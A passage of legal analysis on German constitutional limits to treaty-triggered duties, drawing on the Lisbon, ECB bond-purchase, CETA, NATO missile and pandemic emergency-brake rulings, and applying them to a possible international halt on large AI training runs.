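When a treaty fixes both the subject and the procedure, the EU can impose duties on people in Germany without any further vote in the Bundestag. With EU sanctions, for example, the Council decides unanimously to put someone on a list, and a directly applicable regulation then freezes everything that person owns in the EU. Breaking EU sanctions can be a crime in Germany. Hoffmeister, in *Die Einführung eines neuen Kriminalitätsbereichs „Verletzung von EU-Sanktionen“*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag from September 2022, counted more than 1,200 people and 108 organizations on the sanctions list for the war in Ukraine.

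This is already quite close to an order trigger, because a German duty with criminal penalties begins when an outside body names a person. Germany has accepted it because the treaties describe the power and a German minister can veto any listing.

At the other extreme, parliament cannot approve some decisions in advance at all. The Bundestag has to approve each deployment of German troops abroad, and the Court held that Germany could not give up this requirement even by amending the EU treaties in the ordinary way, with full ratification. It reasoned that military action endangers soldiers and others and can have far-reaching consequences. A halt on AI training involves nothing similar unless a treaty also provides for enforcing it by force.

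The judges named other fields in which they would interpret transfers narrowly, such as criminal law, the main decisions on taxes and spending, social policy, and matters of particular cultural importance like schools and religion. Criminal law matters most for a halt. The list does not include a general power to regulate computing or product safety, but enforcing a halt with prison sentences would bring it into a field that the Court watches closely.

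### Why the crime clause is the nearest thing to a judgment trigger

Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU set minimum rules for defining and punishing particularly serious cross-border crimes. It lists the areas covered, including terrorism, human trafficking, money laundering and computer crime. The Council may add others "on the basis of developments in crime" if it is unanimous and the European Parliament consents.

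The clause works much like a judgment trigger. The treaty sets a broad standard, the Council judges whether a new kind of crime meets it, and the Council's decision activates a dormant power over that kind of crime. As with a dormant duty for AI, governments don't have to negotiate another treaty each time a new danger appears.

The judges called this clause a "dynamic blanket" empowerment and held that using it in effect gave the EU a new power. Article 23 requires a statute for any new power, so every addition to the list needs one. The treaty's criteria, seriousness and a cross-border dimension, did not make the clause precise enough for the Bundestag to consent once in 2008 and leave later additions to ministers.

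A halt would be a harder case than the crime clause in two respects. First, it would bind companies as soon as the outside body decided, and the judges were most suspicious of that sort of direct effect. When the Council adds a crime to the list, the EU still has to pass a directive telling member states to change their laws, and each state has to do so before anyone's conduct becomes illegal. Second, Germany has a veto in the Council, which it might not have in an AI agency.

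It would be an easier case in another, probably more important, respect. An addition to the crime list gives the EU power to make law repeatedly over a whole field of conduct. A judgment trigger for a halt would activate a single prohibition that the Bundestag had already written and debated, and the outside body would gain no new power. The clause would then resemble the sanctions power more than the crime clause, provided that the standard was reasonably precise, but "unacceptable risk" is not very precise. The clause would resemble the crime clause much more if the body could also lower the computing threshold or add new kinds of training to the ban.

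The Court objected to vague clauses and also restricted the form of parliament's consent. For the bridging clauses, it ruled that parliament may not approve a change "in reserve", meaning in general terms before a specific proposal exists. For example, the Bundestag could not have passed a law in 2009 that allowed German ministers to accept majority voting on environmental policy at a time of their choosing. A dormant halt is open to the same objection if the statute accepts whatever an agency decides later. The objection is weaker if the statute spells out the duty, the condition and the consequences, because parliament has then approved something specific and left only the date open.

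### Narrow interpretation as an alternative

The judges interpreted another worrying part of Article 83 narrowly instead of requiring a new vote. It lets the EU create criminal rules in any field where it has already harmonized the law, if those rules are "essential" for carrying out its policy there. The judges thought that this power might have no limits and that such a provision was unconstitutional as it stood. They upheld it by reading it to mean that the EU may use the power only if it can show a serious gap in enforcement that only the threat of punishment can close.

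American justices did much the same in the benzene case. A German court could uphold a vague trigger that depends on the outside body's judgment but require that body to prove a serious danger. As in the benzene case, the risk is that nobody could prove it.

The judges also placed in the protected core the criminal-law principle that the state may punish only people who are at fault. If a foreign body started a halt suddenly, this principle could be violated by punishing an engineer who had no way of knowing that the duty had begun. Parliament could deal with this fairly easily by requiring official publication in Germany before any penalty applies.

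### The Responsibility for Integration Act

The replacement statute, the Responsibility for Integration Act, dates from September 22, 2009, twelve weeks after the judgment. Parliament amended it on December 1, the day the Treaty of Lisbon took effect. *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, the Bundestag's English version of the Act, shows how closely parliament followed the Court, clause by clause.

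The Act controls how Germany votes in Brussels. Under the general bridging clause, the flexibility clause and the crime clause, the German representative may vote yes only after a statute permitting it has entered into force. Under most of the special bridging clauses, a decision of the Bundestag is enough, and the government may request one. Without the required statute or decision, the representative "must reject the proposal".

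The representative may not abstain either, because an abstention does not prevent the Council from reaching unanimity and could therefore let a proposal through.

The Act also lets the Bundestag instruct the German representative to pull the "emergency brake" on a proposed EU criminal law directive if the Bundestag considers it incompatible with basic features of German criminal justice. The representative must then refer the proposal to the heads of government. The Court had insisted that parliament control this power as well.

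To speed up decisions, the Act requires the government to explain each proposal and its effects within two weeks of forwarding it, or sooner if the matter is urgent, and requires both chambers to take account of the EU's deadlines. If the chambers miss a deadline, that counts as a refusal. This default protects parliament well when a proposal would give the EU more power, but in a halt law it would have the less welcome effect of letting training continue whenever the Bundestag failed to act in time.

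The mechanism also depends on Germany's veto. A rule on how the German minister votes can keep an EU decision from binding Germany because the decision needs every government's vote. The Executive Council in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can decide by majority, and Germany might not even have a seat on it. The Bundestag therefore could not rely on controlling a German vote and would need a domestic safeguard, such as a confirming act or a right to opt out.

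### The crime clause in use

The EU first used the crime clause in 2022, as Peers (2024) notes in a blog post. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission wanted all member states to treat violations of EU sanctions as crimes. National laws differed widely, and in Estonia and Slovakia a violation was only an administrative offense. On May 25, the Commission proposed adding sanctions violations to the clause's list of crimes.

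The governments agreed on a text at the end of June, but Agence Europe's *EU Council green-lights adding violation of EU sanctions* (2022) reported that they could not formally adopt it until the European Parliament had consented and national procedures were complete. The European Parliament consented on July 7. The German government sent its bill to the Bundesrat on July 15. The Bundesrat raised no objection on September 16, and the Bundestag received the bill three days later.

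The bill from the federal government (*Bundesregierung*), *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Entwurf eines Beschlusses des Rates* (2022), has only two articles. One allows the German representative to approve the Council's draft in the version of June 30, or in a version with purely linguistic corrections. The other brings the statute into force on the day after publication. If the ministers had changed the substance of the draft, the permission would no longer have covered it, so this was consent to a specific proposal rather than consent in reserve.

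Hoffmeister, who directed the legal department of the EU's diplomatic service but wrote in a personal capacity, advised the Bundestag that an ordinary majority was enough. He reasoned that the new area of crime would add to the EU's powers without changing or supplementing the content of the Basic Law, so the two-thirds rule did not apply.

The Council adopted the decision on November 28, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States give green light to criminalise violation of EU sanctions*. The German statute must have been in force by then, so it took at most four and a half months, including the summer break. Other countries had to complete their own procedures, so Germany did not necessarily hold up the decision. This is probably about as fast as the procedure normally goes, since nearly everyone in the German government supported the measure and there was a war. It would still be very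 slow for stopping a training run that experts wanted to stop the same week.

The duties on individuals took far longer. The EU passed its directive on sanctions offenses in April 2024, and the German statute implementing it, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen* (2026), dates from February 3, 2026. German criminal law changed more than three years after the Council's decision. A dormant duty would avoid that second delay, because the offense would already be in the statute.

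### Did the Court invent these limits?

The main criticism is that the judges found limits in the Basic Law that its drafters did not put there. Article 38 provides for elections but lists no powers that the Bundestag must keep. Neither the phrase "responsibility for integration" nor the list of sensitive fields appears in the constitution. The Bundestag had also approved the treaty itself, so unelected judges were protecting parliament from its own decision. *German Brakes on Integration* (2009), which the Berlin foreign policy institute SWP published six weeks after the ruling, concluded that the Court had fundamentally redefined the political and legal boundaries of European integration in Germany.

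The list of sensitive fields is the easiest part of the judgment to criticize. The judges denied that any fixed set of powers must remain with the state, but then named fields in which the state must keep substantial room to decide. They said they chose these fields because decisions in them depend heavily on a country's history, language and public debate. That reasoning is persuasive for schools and religion but less obviously so for public spending, and the list as a whole seems to be based more on what states have traditionally done than on what the right to vote requires.

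The Court's own defense begins with Article 23 of the Basic Law, which expressly makes the protected core a limit on European integration. Democracy is part of that core. The judges reasoned that elections no longer serve the purpose of Article 38 if voters cannot influence the people who govern them. *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), a summary the Court issued with the judgment, adds that the European Parliament could not fill the gap, because votes in European elections do not count equally from one country to another and those elections do not produce a government and an opposition. National parliaments therefore had to remain the main source of democratic consent.

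The result was also milder than much of the judgment's language. The judges let the treaty stand, and parliament can still approve a use of any of the five clauses in the table by passing a law or holding a vote. They mostly required the Bundestag to decide more often, and removed few decisions from its control.

The criticism therefore seems stronger against the list of fields than against the requirement of a parliamentary vote, and a dormant halt would depend more on the vote requirement. The judges pointed out that a British statute of 2008 already required Parliament's approval before ministers could agree to use the bridging clauses. Britain's Parliament, however, had chosen that rule itself. In Germany, the Bundestag had asked in April 2008 only that the government seek its agreement before the EU's criminal powers grew, but the Court ruled that agreement was not enough and that the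 Bundestag would have to legislate.

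## Can a German court stop an outside body's decision afterwards? The bond-purchase judgment of 2020

A German court cannot annul an outside body's decision, but it can forbid German authorities to carry it out. The Federal Constitutional Court did this on May 5, 2020, against a European Central Bank (ECB) bond-buying program. The Bundestag had approved the ECB's powers by statute long before, and the approval was still valid. The judges found that the ECB had exceeded those powers, mainly because it had not given adequate reasons. The purchases continued because the ECB supplied its reasons before the Court's deadline.

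### Two trillion euros of bonds

In March 2015 the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area began buying government bonds because prices were rising more slowly than the ECB wanted. The ECB expected the purchases to make borrowing cheaper, encourage spending and bring inflation back to just under 2 percent. By November 2019 the purchases came to about €2.09 trillion. The ECB set the terms, but the national central banks did 90 percent of the buying, mostly of their own governments' bonds. In Germany, therefore, the program depended on the Bundesbank, the German central bank, much as a treaty body's halt might depend on a national regulator.

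The EU treaties give the ECB control of monetary policy and leave economic policy mostly to the member states. More than 1,700 people complained to the Constitutional Court that the ECB was conducting economic policy, because bond purchases on this scale made it so much cheaper for governments to borrow. They also argued that the ECB was breaking a treaty ban on financing governments.

The complainants relied on the right to vote, as the challengers of the Lisbon treaty had done. If an EU body takes a power that no parliament gave it, German voters are subject to an authority they never approved and cannot influence. But they could not sue the ECB in the Constitutional Court, which hears complaints only against German public authority. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) instead dealt with the charge that the German government and the Bundestag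 had violated voters' rights by doing nothing about the program.

In the headnotes of its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 6 December 2022* (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court defends such suits by voters, arguing that the right to democratic self-determination would be meaningless without them.

### When the Court may intervene

In ultra vires review, the Court intervenes only if an EU body has exceeded its powers in a way that is both manifest and structurally significant. A breach is structurally significant if it shifts considerable power from the member states to the EU. Such a step would generally have required a treaty amendment or a new German statute.

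The word "manifest" is less demanding than it sounds, because the judges may find a breach manifest after long and careful interpretation, even if scholars and politicians have defended the measure.

The stronger restraint is that the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose job is to interpret the EU treaties, normally rules first. The German judges must respect its ruling even when there are weighty arguments against it, unless the reasoning is so deficient that the result is objectively arbitrary. The Constitutional Court presented this rule as a way to avoid two dangers. EU law would soon differ from country to country if every national court freely judged EU acts, but if none ever did, EU bodies could enlarge their own powers just by interpreting the treaties generously.

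### Why the judges rejected the answer from Luxembourg

The EU Court had upheld the program in December 2018. It treated the program as monetary policy mainly because its aim was price stability and the ECB's statute expressly allows the bank to buy bonds. It accepted that the purchases affected government finances and that the ECB had foreseen this. But it reasoned that the ECB cannot influence inflation without affecting the wider economy, so foreseeable side effects did not turn monetary policy into economic policy. It also considered proportionality, the principle that a measure must not go further than its aim requires, but gave the ECB broad discretion and looked only for "manifest" errors.

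Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020) reports that the Constitutional Court decided by seven votes to one that the EU Court's review was "not comprehensible". The German word for "comprehensible", *nachvollziehbar*, describes reasoning that a reader can follow. German law tests proportionality in three steps: a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it, and appropriate, with benefits that justify its harms. The EU Court went through the first two steps, but at the third it discussed only the risk that central banks would lose money on the bonds. It did not weigh the effects on savers, pensions or house prices, or the possibility that cheap credit was keeping failing companies in business.

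The German judges thought proportionality could not limit the ECB's powers if courts did not consider most of the harm, because the ECB could then pursue almost any economic policy as long as it stated a monetary aim. The judges concluded that the EU Court had itself exceeded its powers, and that this part of its ruling did not bind Germany. According to EU Law Live's *PSPP*, the Constitutional Court had never before said this of an EU Court judgment.

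Part of this argument is weak. The German judges complained that the EU Court considers actual effects in virtually every other area of law, including discrimination and trade barriers. Yet they also acknowledged that it generally skips the final weighing step, and that its light review of expert bodies may well fit its traditional case law. It is hard to call such a long-standing approach arbitrary, even if it is wrong. The judges argued more persuasively that light review may be suitable for deciding whether a policy is wise, but not whether a body had the power to adopt it.

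### The fault lay in missing reasons

After setting aside the EU Court's answer, the judges themselves examined the ECB's decisions. The ECB had said that inflation was still below its target and that no milder measure would work. But it had not forecast the economic side effects, and nothing showed that its Governing Council had weighed them against the benefits. The decisions therefore exceeded the ECB's powers, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020).

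The judges said they could not decide whether the purchases did more harm than good until the ECB had explained itself. They accepted the program's aim and, with considerable reservations, the EU Court's view that the purchases were not disguised government financing, partly because the central banks could buy no more than a third of any one government bond issue. They saw no threat to the Bundestag's control over the budget, but warned that a later change making Germany share other countries' losses would violate the Basic Law.

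The ECB's independence led the judges to examine it more strictly. The treaties protect the bank from political instructions, which also means that voters have less influence over it. The judges reasoned that this independence covers how the ECB uses its powers but not how far those powers extend, so courts must fully review those limits. Courts would probably treat an AI agency that no government could instruct the same way. Its scientific expertise might persuade a court to accept its risk estimates, but not its own view of its powers.

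### What German authorities had to do

The government and the Bundestag had to press the ECB to assess whether the program was proportionate, and had to keep monitoring it. The Bundesbank could keep buying bonds for at most three months while it coordinated with the other central banks. After that it had to stop unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing, with comprehensible reasons, that the program's economic effects were not out of proportion to its monetary aim. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have had to arrange to sell the bonds it already held, possibly over a long period.

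The judges based this remedy on a general rule that German ministries, agencies and courts may not help prepare or carry out an act that exceeds an EU body's powers. They added that if there are signs that an act exceeds those powers, every German authority must check for itself whether it does. The judgment concerned the EU, but the reasoning could extend to other bodies to which Germany has given powers by treaty.

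Suppose the Bundestag approved a treaty that let an agency pause training runs posing an unacceptable risk of loss of human control. If the agency paused a run because it used too much electricity, a German regulator might have to refuse to enforce the order. The Bundestag's approval of the treaty could be valid without covering that decision.

A court could also object to an agency's order that stays within the agency's subject. If the agency paused all large runs indefinitely, citing "worrisome" behavior and never mentioning the costs, its order would have much the same defect as the ECB's decisions. The comparison isn't exact, because the EU treaties expressly require proportionality and an AI treaty might not. The Constitutional Court also expected more thorough weighing as the bond program grew and continued, so a brief pause of a single run should need less explanation than an indefinite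 pause of a whole industry.

A finding trigger is the least vulnerable to this kind of challenge. If the statute sets the passing score and the consequence, the legislature has already weighed the drawbacks, and the agency only has to show how it measured the score. With a judgment or order trigger, the agency weighs the drawbacks itself and must be able to prove that it did. It would be sensible for a treaty to say what reasons the agency must give, and how soon.

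### Five years to a judgment, two months to a settlement

The complaints had been pending since 2015 (Mayer 2020, *To Boldly Go Where No Court Has Gone Before*). In July 2017 the Constitutional Court suspended the case and sent questions to the European Court of Justice, which took nearly seventeen months to answer. The Constitutional Court held a two-day hearing in July 2019, which the ECB chose not to attend, and gave judgment nine months later. The complainants applied five times for interim orders, in 2017 and 2019. The judges refused each time, chiefly because such an order would have prejudged the main case. The central banks bought most of the disputed bonds while the case was pending.

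The dispute over the missing reasons ended much faster. On June 3 and 4, 2020, the Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of the purchases and adopted two decisions on their proportionality. On June 26 the Bundesbank gave the finance ministry several ECB documents, some of them classified. The ministry forwarded its copies to the Bundestag, where members could read them in the secret records office. On July 2, fifty-eight days after the judgment, a broad majority of the Bundestag resolved that the ECB had met the Court's requirements, and the Bundesbank never had to withdraw from the purchases.

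Some complainants were not satisfied. *Alliance Citizens' Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021), a statement from their side published by Bündnis Bürgerwille, objected that most of the documents were secret and that even the Court had not seen them. These complainants had applied for access in August 2020. Another complainant asked the Court to declare that the government and the Bundestag still had to obtain a proper assessment.

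The Court dismissed both applications in April 2021 and published its decision in May. It held that an order to enforce a judgment cannot be used to review what the authorities did after the judgment. In any case, the government and parliament have wide discretion in correcting such a violation. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021), they would have exceeded that discretion only by doing nothing, taking plainly unsuitable measures, or falling well short of the aim. The Court did not decide whether the ECB's new reasons were good enough in every respect.

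An outside body should therefore find it much easier to repair a decision than the judgment's severe language suggests, because it has to produce an assessment that the government and a parliamentary majority are willing to accept. Secrecy need not prevent this, which would matter to an AI agency whose evidence included details of dangerous capabilities. But the German government and the Bundestag were sympathetic to the ECB. Fabbrini, a scholar at the Brexit Institute of Dublin City University, points out that both had been very critical of the judgment, and he considers the July resolution the key to closing the case in Germany. A parliament that disliked a halt could examine similar documents and declare them inadequate.

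The European Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, opened a case against Germany on June 9, 2021. It alleged that the judgment violated principles including the primacy of EU law, according to Wahl's *Recent JHA-Relevant Infringement Procedures*. Primacy requires national courts to apply EU law where it conflicts with national law. The Commission closed the case on December 2, citing "very strong" German commitments to respect primacy, according to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB 'quantitative easing'*. But the German government made those commitments, and it cannot tell the Constitutional Court how to decide future cases.

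### The Court's restraint since 2020

The next major case concerned the EU's recovery fund after the COVID-19 pandemic. The member states allowed the Commission to borrow up to €750 billion by 2026, and Germany approved this by a statute that the Constitutional Court had briefly delayed in 2021. The complainants argued that the treaties gave the EU no power to borrow on this scale.

In December 2022 the Court rejected their complaints by six votes to one, although the majority had serious doubts about the borrowing. The treaties contain no specific power to borrow on capital markets. The EU had relied on a clause about exceptional difficulties, yet it had set aside at least 37 percent of the money for climate goals, which have little obvious connection with the pandemic. The authorized borrowing was also larger than the EU's annual budget in both 2021 and 2022. The judges nevertheless found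 the EU's interpretation at least tenable, as long as the borrowing remained a response to the pandemic and had a fixed maximum and an end date.

They also described the test in terms more favorable to the EU. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022) says an excess is manifest when no "serious legal point of view" can support the power claimed. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 statement that an excess can be manifest even if finding it takes meticulous interpretation. Justice Peter Müller dissented, accusing his colleagues of leaving every important question open and retreating from the substance of ultra vires review. He would at least have asked the EU Court for a ruling. The majority saw no need because it did not expect the EU Court to interpret the EU's powers more narrowly than the majority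 itself had.

Verfassungsblog's *An early Christmas Gift from Karlsruhe?* (2022), written three days after the ruling, noted that the Court had avoided another direct conflict with the EU, but called its assessment of the fund only "seemingly constructive". The case was also easier for the judges than the one in 2020, because the Bundestag had voted on this borrowing with its purpose and maximum amount already fixed, whereas the ECB had expanded and extended its purchases without any vote in Germany.

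In September 2025, the Constitutional Court decided another case, about a church charity's freedom to require employees to be church members. The charity, the Diakonie, wanted the court to disregard *Egenberger*, a 2018 EU Court judgment that had limited this freedom. The judges found the EU Court's interpretation defensible and refused. The Diakonie still won in part, because a German labor court had overlooked the discretion that EU law left it.

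The 2025 decision matters to companies mainly because of what it says about who can sue. A legal entity has no vote, so it cannot base an ultra vires complaint on the right to vote. Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025) explains that such an entity may raise the argument only as part of a complaint that German authorities have violated another of its rights. An AI developer facing a halt would need to find such a right, perhaps the freedom to carry on its business. Its German employees and customers could still try to sue as voters, but they would have to show a manifest and structurally significant excess of power.

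### Does the judgment invite other courts to defy EU law?

When the Commission opened its case, it called the judgment "a dangerous precedent" for the highest courts of other member states (quoted in Brussels Report's *Primacy of EU law is being undermined*, 2021). If German judges may ignore an EU ruling that they find badly reasoned, judges elsewhere can claim the same right, perhaps with worse motives. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2021) argued that the German court had challenged the EU Court's sole authority to decide whether EU acts are valid, and that the Commission was right to respond.

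Other critics object to the German court's procedure. Giegerich (2021) writes in *All's well that ends well?* that the court "brushed aside" a ruling it had itself requested from the EU Court. Rocha notes in a guide to the dispute that it also did not send the case back with its objections before declaring the ruling invalid in Germany. A second reference would have taken longer, but it would have given the EU Court a chance to supply the missing reasoning.

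The main defense is that the EU has only the powers its members have given it, as the treaties themselves state. A post on EU Law Analysis (2025) argues that ultra vires review is widespread among national courts and belongs to the EU's legal order. On this view, a court that enforces the limits of a transfer of powers is upholding the treaties. The Constitutional Court argues that an EU body could otherwise amend a treaty by interpreting it, without any parliament's consent.

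The defense justifies having some national review, but it does not show that the Court used it well in 2020. The judges applied an exceptional remedy to a disputed question of legal method, and within two months the authorities settled the matter with documents the Court never examined. The later cases are easier to defend because the judges asked only whether the EU's position was tenable.

The Commission's worry would be more serious for an AI treaty. If the treaty had no court like the EU Court to settle what its agency may do, each country's courts would interpret the agency's powers for themselves. A court in one country could release that country's laboratories from a pause that still bound their competitors elsewhere, and other governments would then have less reason to hold their own companies to it.

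## How does German law treat duties triggered by a treaty committee, an ally or an expert institute?

German law allows an outside trigger most readily when parliament has set a threshold and experts only report whether it has been crossed, and much less readily when a committee or institute can change the rule itself. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld pandemic restrictions that began automatically at a published infection rate, but it doubted a trade committee's power to amend a treaty and a health institute's power to redefine a legal term on its website. A 1984 ruling fits this pattern poorly, because the Court let an American president decide whether to fire nuclear missiles from German soil on the basis of very general treaties that the Bundestag had approved almost thirty years earlier.

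### Which article of the Basic Law would apply?

The Lisbon and bond-purchase judgments concerned the EU, and an AI treaty body would probably not be an EU institution. Its powers could fall under Article 59(2), Article 24(1) or Article 23 of the Basic Law, depending on what the treaty lets it do and who signs.

Under Article 59(2), the ordinary rule for treaties, parliament must pass an approval act before Germany concludes a treaty that regulates its political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation, as a ban on training large AI models surely would. This article might be enough if the treaty only obliged Germany to stop its own companies and German authorities decided when and how.

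Article 24(1) lets the federal legislature transfer sovereign powers to international organizations. It is relevant when the outside body's decision takes legal effect in Germany without further German consent. The legislature can make the transfer by ordinary statute, although the Court has described such a transfer as a constitutional amendment in substance.

Article 23, which requires a two-thirds majority for some transfers of sovereign powers, covers the EU and treaties closely tied to it. The Court has applied it to a patent court that EU states set up by a separate treaty. An AI treaty could easily come under Article 23, because the EU already regulates the largest AI models and might well sign the treaty alongside its member states.

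### The trade committee that could rewrite its own treaty

The EU and its member states jointly signed the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada, most of which has applied provisionally since September 2017. CETA's Joint Committee, which Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner co-chair, is probably the closest thing to an AI treaty body that German judges have examined.

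The Committee's decisions bind both sides, "subject to the completion of any necessary internal requirements and procedures". The protocols and annexes make up most of the agreement's text, and the Committee can amend all of them except several annexes on investment and services. It can also extend the agreement to new kinds of intellectual property, and its interpretations bind the tribunals that hear investors' claims. It acts only by mutual consent, so Canada cannot outvote the EU.

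More than 190,000 people filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court, and the Left party's group in the Bundestag brought a separate case. In an order of February 9, 2022, the court rejected the challenges but explained its concerns about the Committee. The agreement says the parties "may approve" an amendment that the Committee adopts, which leaves unclear whether an amendment can take effect without their approval. Germany also has no seat on the Committee and can influence the EU's position there only through the Council, where ministers usually decide by qualified majority and can outvote Germany.

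If both things happened, no one accountable to German voters would have chosen or instructed the people who changed the rules. The judges doubted that such decisions would have the democratic legitimation the Basic Law requires. The Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit application directed against the provisional application* (2022), also briefly states their separate doubt about the EU's role. The EU might be passing on to the Committee some of the powers the member states gave it, which Article 23 may not allow.

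The judges had these doubts even though CETA expressly imposes no obligations on private persons and does not let them invoke it in a domestic court. A committee decision would have applied to a German company only through a further EU or German act. A treaty body that could directly halt a training run would raise stronger doubts.

### How a German veto removed the problem for a while

The Federal Constitutional Court had already suggested a solution in 2016, when the complainants asked for an interim order to stop Germany from agreeing to provisional application. It heard the parties on October 12 and refused the order the next day. The judges thought an order would probably have wrecked the agreement and would have made Germany and the EU look unreliable to other trading partners. They added that democratic control of the Committee was likely to be assured only if Germany had to approve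 any decision affecting the member states' powers or the scope of the EU's powers. The governments could agree, for example, to settle the EU's position in the Committee unanimously. As a last resort, Germany had to be able to end provisional application by written notice.

Fifteen days later the governments attached statements to their decision. Statement 19 provides that the EU and its members settle their position "by common accord" where a Committee decision falls within the member states' competence. The European Commission declared that it did not intend to propose amendments or binding interpretations before the German case was over. Germany and Austria declared that they could use the right to give notice.

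In 2022 the judges held that this was enough. The text of statement 19 covers only matters within the member states' competence, but the judges read it broadly, concluding from its history and context that any position on a Committee decision needs the German representative's consent. Because this gave Germany a veto, they saw no threat to the constitutional core during provisional application. They left the larger question open.

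Neither the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nor its later version guarantees Germany a seat on the council that would change the thresholds, so both would fare poorly under this standard. A German veto would satisfy the judges, but if every party demanded one, the council could no longer act within a day or two.

The complainants had also challenged parliament's future approval of CETA. The Court dismissed that part as premature, since a citizen can challenge an approval act only after both chambers have passed it. The government sought consent under Article 59(2) with its bill, *Gesetz zu dem Umfassenden Wirtschafts- und Handelsabkommen (CETA)* (2022). According to Carleton University, the government made ratification depend on further declarations between the EU and Canada, including one limiting the Joint Committee's powers. The Bundestag approved the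 agreement on December 1, 2022, by 559 votes to 110, and the Bundesrat consented on December 16.

According to a Bundestag paper from that debate, the government had promised the Court that the committees would not decide matters within the member states' competence during provisional application. The promise covers only that period. CETA can take full effect only when every member state has ratified it (DW, *German lawmakers greenlight EU-Canada free trade agreement*, 2022), and the 2022 order did not settle what the Committee may do after that.

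### An American president as an organ of NATO

The 1984 missile case was much more favorable to outside decisions. In 1979 the NATO governments decided to station new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and in November 1983 West Germany gave its final consent to Pershing II and cruise missiles on its territory. Only the American president could authorize their use. He was supposed to consult the allies before a selective strike and give particular weight to the views of the country from which the missiles would be launched, but he could skip the consultation if there was a surprise attack.

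The Green group in the Bundestag argued that the government could not agree to this without a new statute. The government thought it had transferred no sovereign power. The judges rejected the Greens' application by seven votes to one, but they also rejected the government's view of Article 24. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) introduces the full ruling.

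The judges reasoned that Germany alone could no longer decide whether anyone used these weapons from its territory, and that this amounted to a transfer of sovereign power. Article 24(1) allows such transfers only to international organizations, and the United States is not one. The judges got around this restriction by treating the American president, when he made this decision, as a "special organ of NATO". The label is rather artificial, since the same man commanded the missiles as head of the American armed forces, but the allies had agreed on the deployment together and Germany had consented to it only for NATO purposes.

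Under the ruling, a transfer takes place when Germany consents, even if the power "may only become relevant in the future" and depends on conditions that may never arise. The outside body need not be able to give orders to individuals for a transfer to occur. Parliament therefore cannot avoid Article 24 for a dormant duty by arguing that an AI agency will probably never use its power. If the agency's judgment would determine when a German ban applies, Germany arguably transfers a power as soon as it ratifies.

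The transfer needed a statute, and the judges held that the Bundestag's 1955 acts approving the NATO treaty and the treaty on stationing foreign troops were enough. Neither treaty expressly gives anyone power over nuclear missiles, but the judges thought a founding treaty need only describe the future program specifically enough for its subject. They thought defense requires fairly open language because weapons and threats change, detailed rules would soon be obsolete, and the allies must be able to take "rapid and adaptable measures". Only a fundamental change to the program would have required a new law.

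The judges also held that consultation was enough and Germany did not need a veto, "at least for this very politically sensitive area". They left open whether they would accept a transfer that ruled out any German influence or treated Germany worse than similar states.

The Greens also relied on Article 59(2), but the judges refused to extend it from treaties to a government's declarations under an existing treaty. They reasoned that foreign policy belongs mainly to the executive, which can react quickly, and that parliament can cut the budget or elect another chancellor if it dislikes the result.

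This is the best German precedent for supporters of a halt treaty. AI changes at least as fast as weapons did in the 1980s, so the judges' argument for open language also applies here. If the Bundestag could agree in 1955 to decisions about missiles that did not yet exist, it could presumably agree now to decisions about future AI models.

Justice Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz, the dissenter, thought the Bundestag had not agreed to this. He wrote that, on the majority's interpretation, the 1955 acts had authorized the government indefinitely to accept weapons of a kind nobody could then imagine. He also argued that inconvenience in international practice did not justify loosening the requirement of a statute, which exists to protect parliament. The Lisbon judgment, with its ban on blank checks, is closer in spirit to his dissent than to the majority opinion.

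There is a more basic reason to doubt that the missile ruling would save a halt. The ruling concerned what an ally could do with its own weapons, and the judges stressed that declarations of this kind cannot by themselves change domestic law. A halt, by contrast, would tell German companies and researchers what they may not do. Nolte (1994), in *Bundeswehreinsätze in kollektiven Sicherheitssystemen*, also finds that the Court departed from the missile ruling in its 1994 judgment on sending troops abroad, where the issue was whether allied command powers transfer sovereign rights or only restrict them. Even so, a 2024 Bundestag research paper returned to the missile ruling when the United States and Germany announced a new deployment of long-range weapons.

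### The emergency brake of 2021

Germany has also used triggers that depend on its own experts. The clearest example is the "federal emergency brake", which parliament added to the infection protection law in April 2021. It relied on figures published by the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency. If, on three consecutive days, a city or district had recorded more than 100 new coronavirus infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days, restrictions began there two days later. They ended two days after the rate had stayed below 100 for five working days.

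Once the number was high enough, restrictions took effect without an order from any official. People could not leave home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. without a permitted reason, and a household could meet only one other person. Anyone who broke these rules risked a fine. In the terms of the sample halt clauses, this was a finding trigger without a confirming act.

The Federal Constitutional Court refused in May 2021 to suspend the curfew while the case was pending, as *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021) reports. In November it upheld both the curfew and the contact limits in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). Its reasoning answers several objections that an AI company would probably raise.

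One objection was that parliament had taken over the work of the administration, which normally decides when a general rule applies to a particular place. The judges accepted a modest shift of power. Officials still interpreted the rules and punished violations, and parliament had good reason to want a uniform national rule because the states had applied earlier agreements inconsistently.

The complainants also objected that they had no official order to challenge. The judges replied that anyone affected could ask an administrative court to declare that the restriction did not apply to them. A company affected by an automatic halt could presumably do the same, for instance by arguing that its training run was smaller than the size set in the statute.

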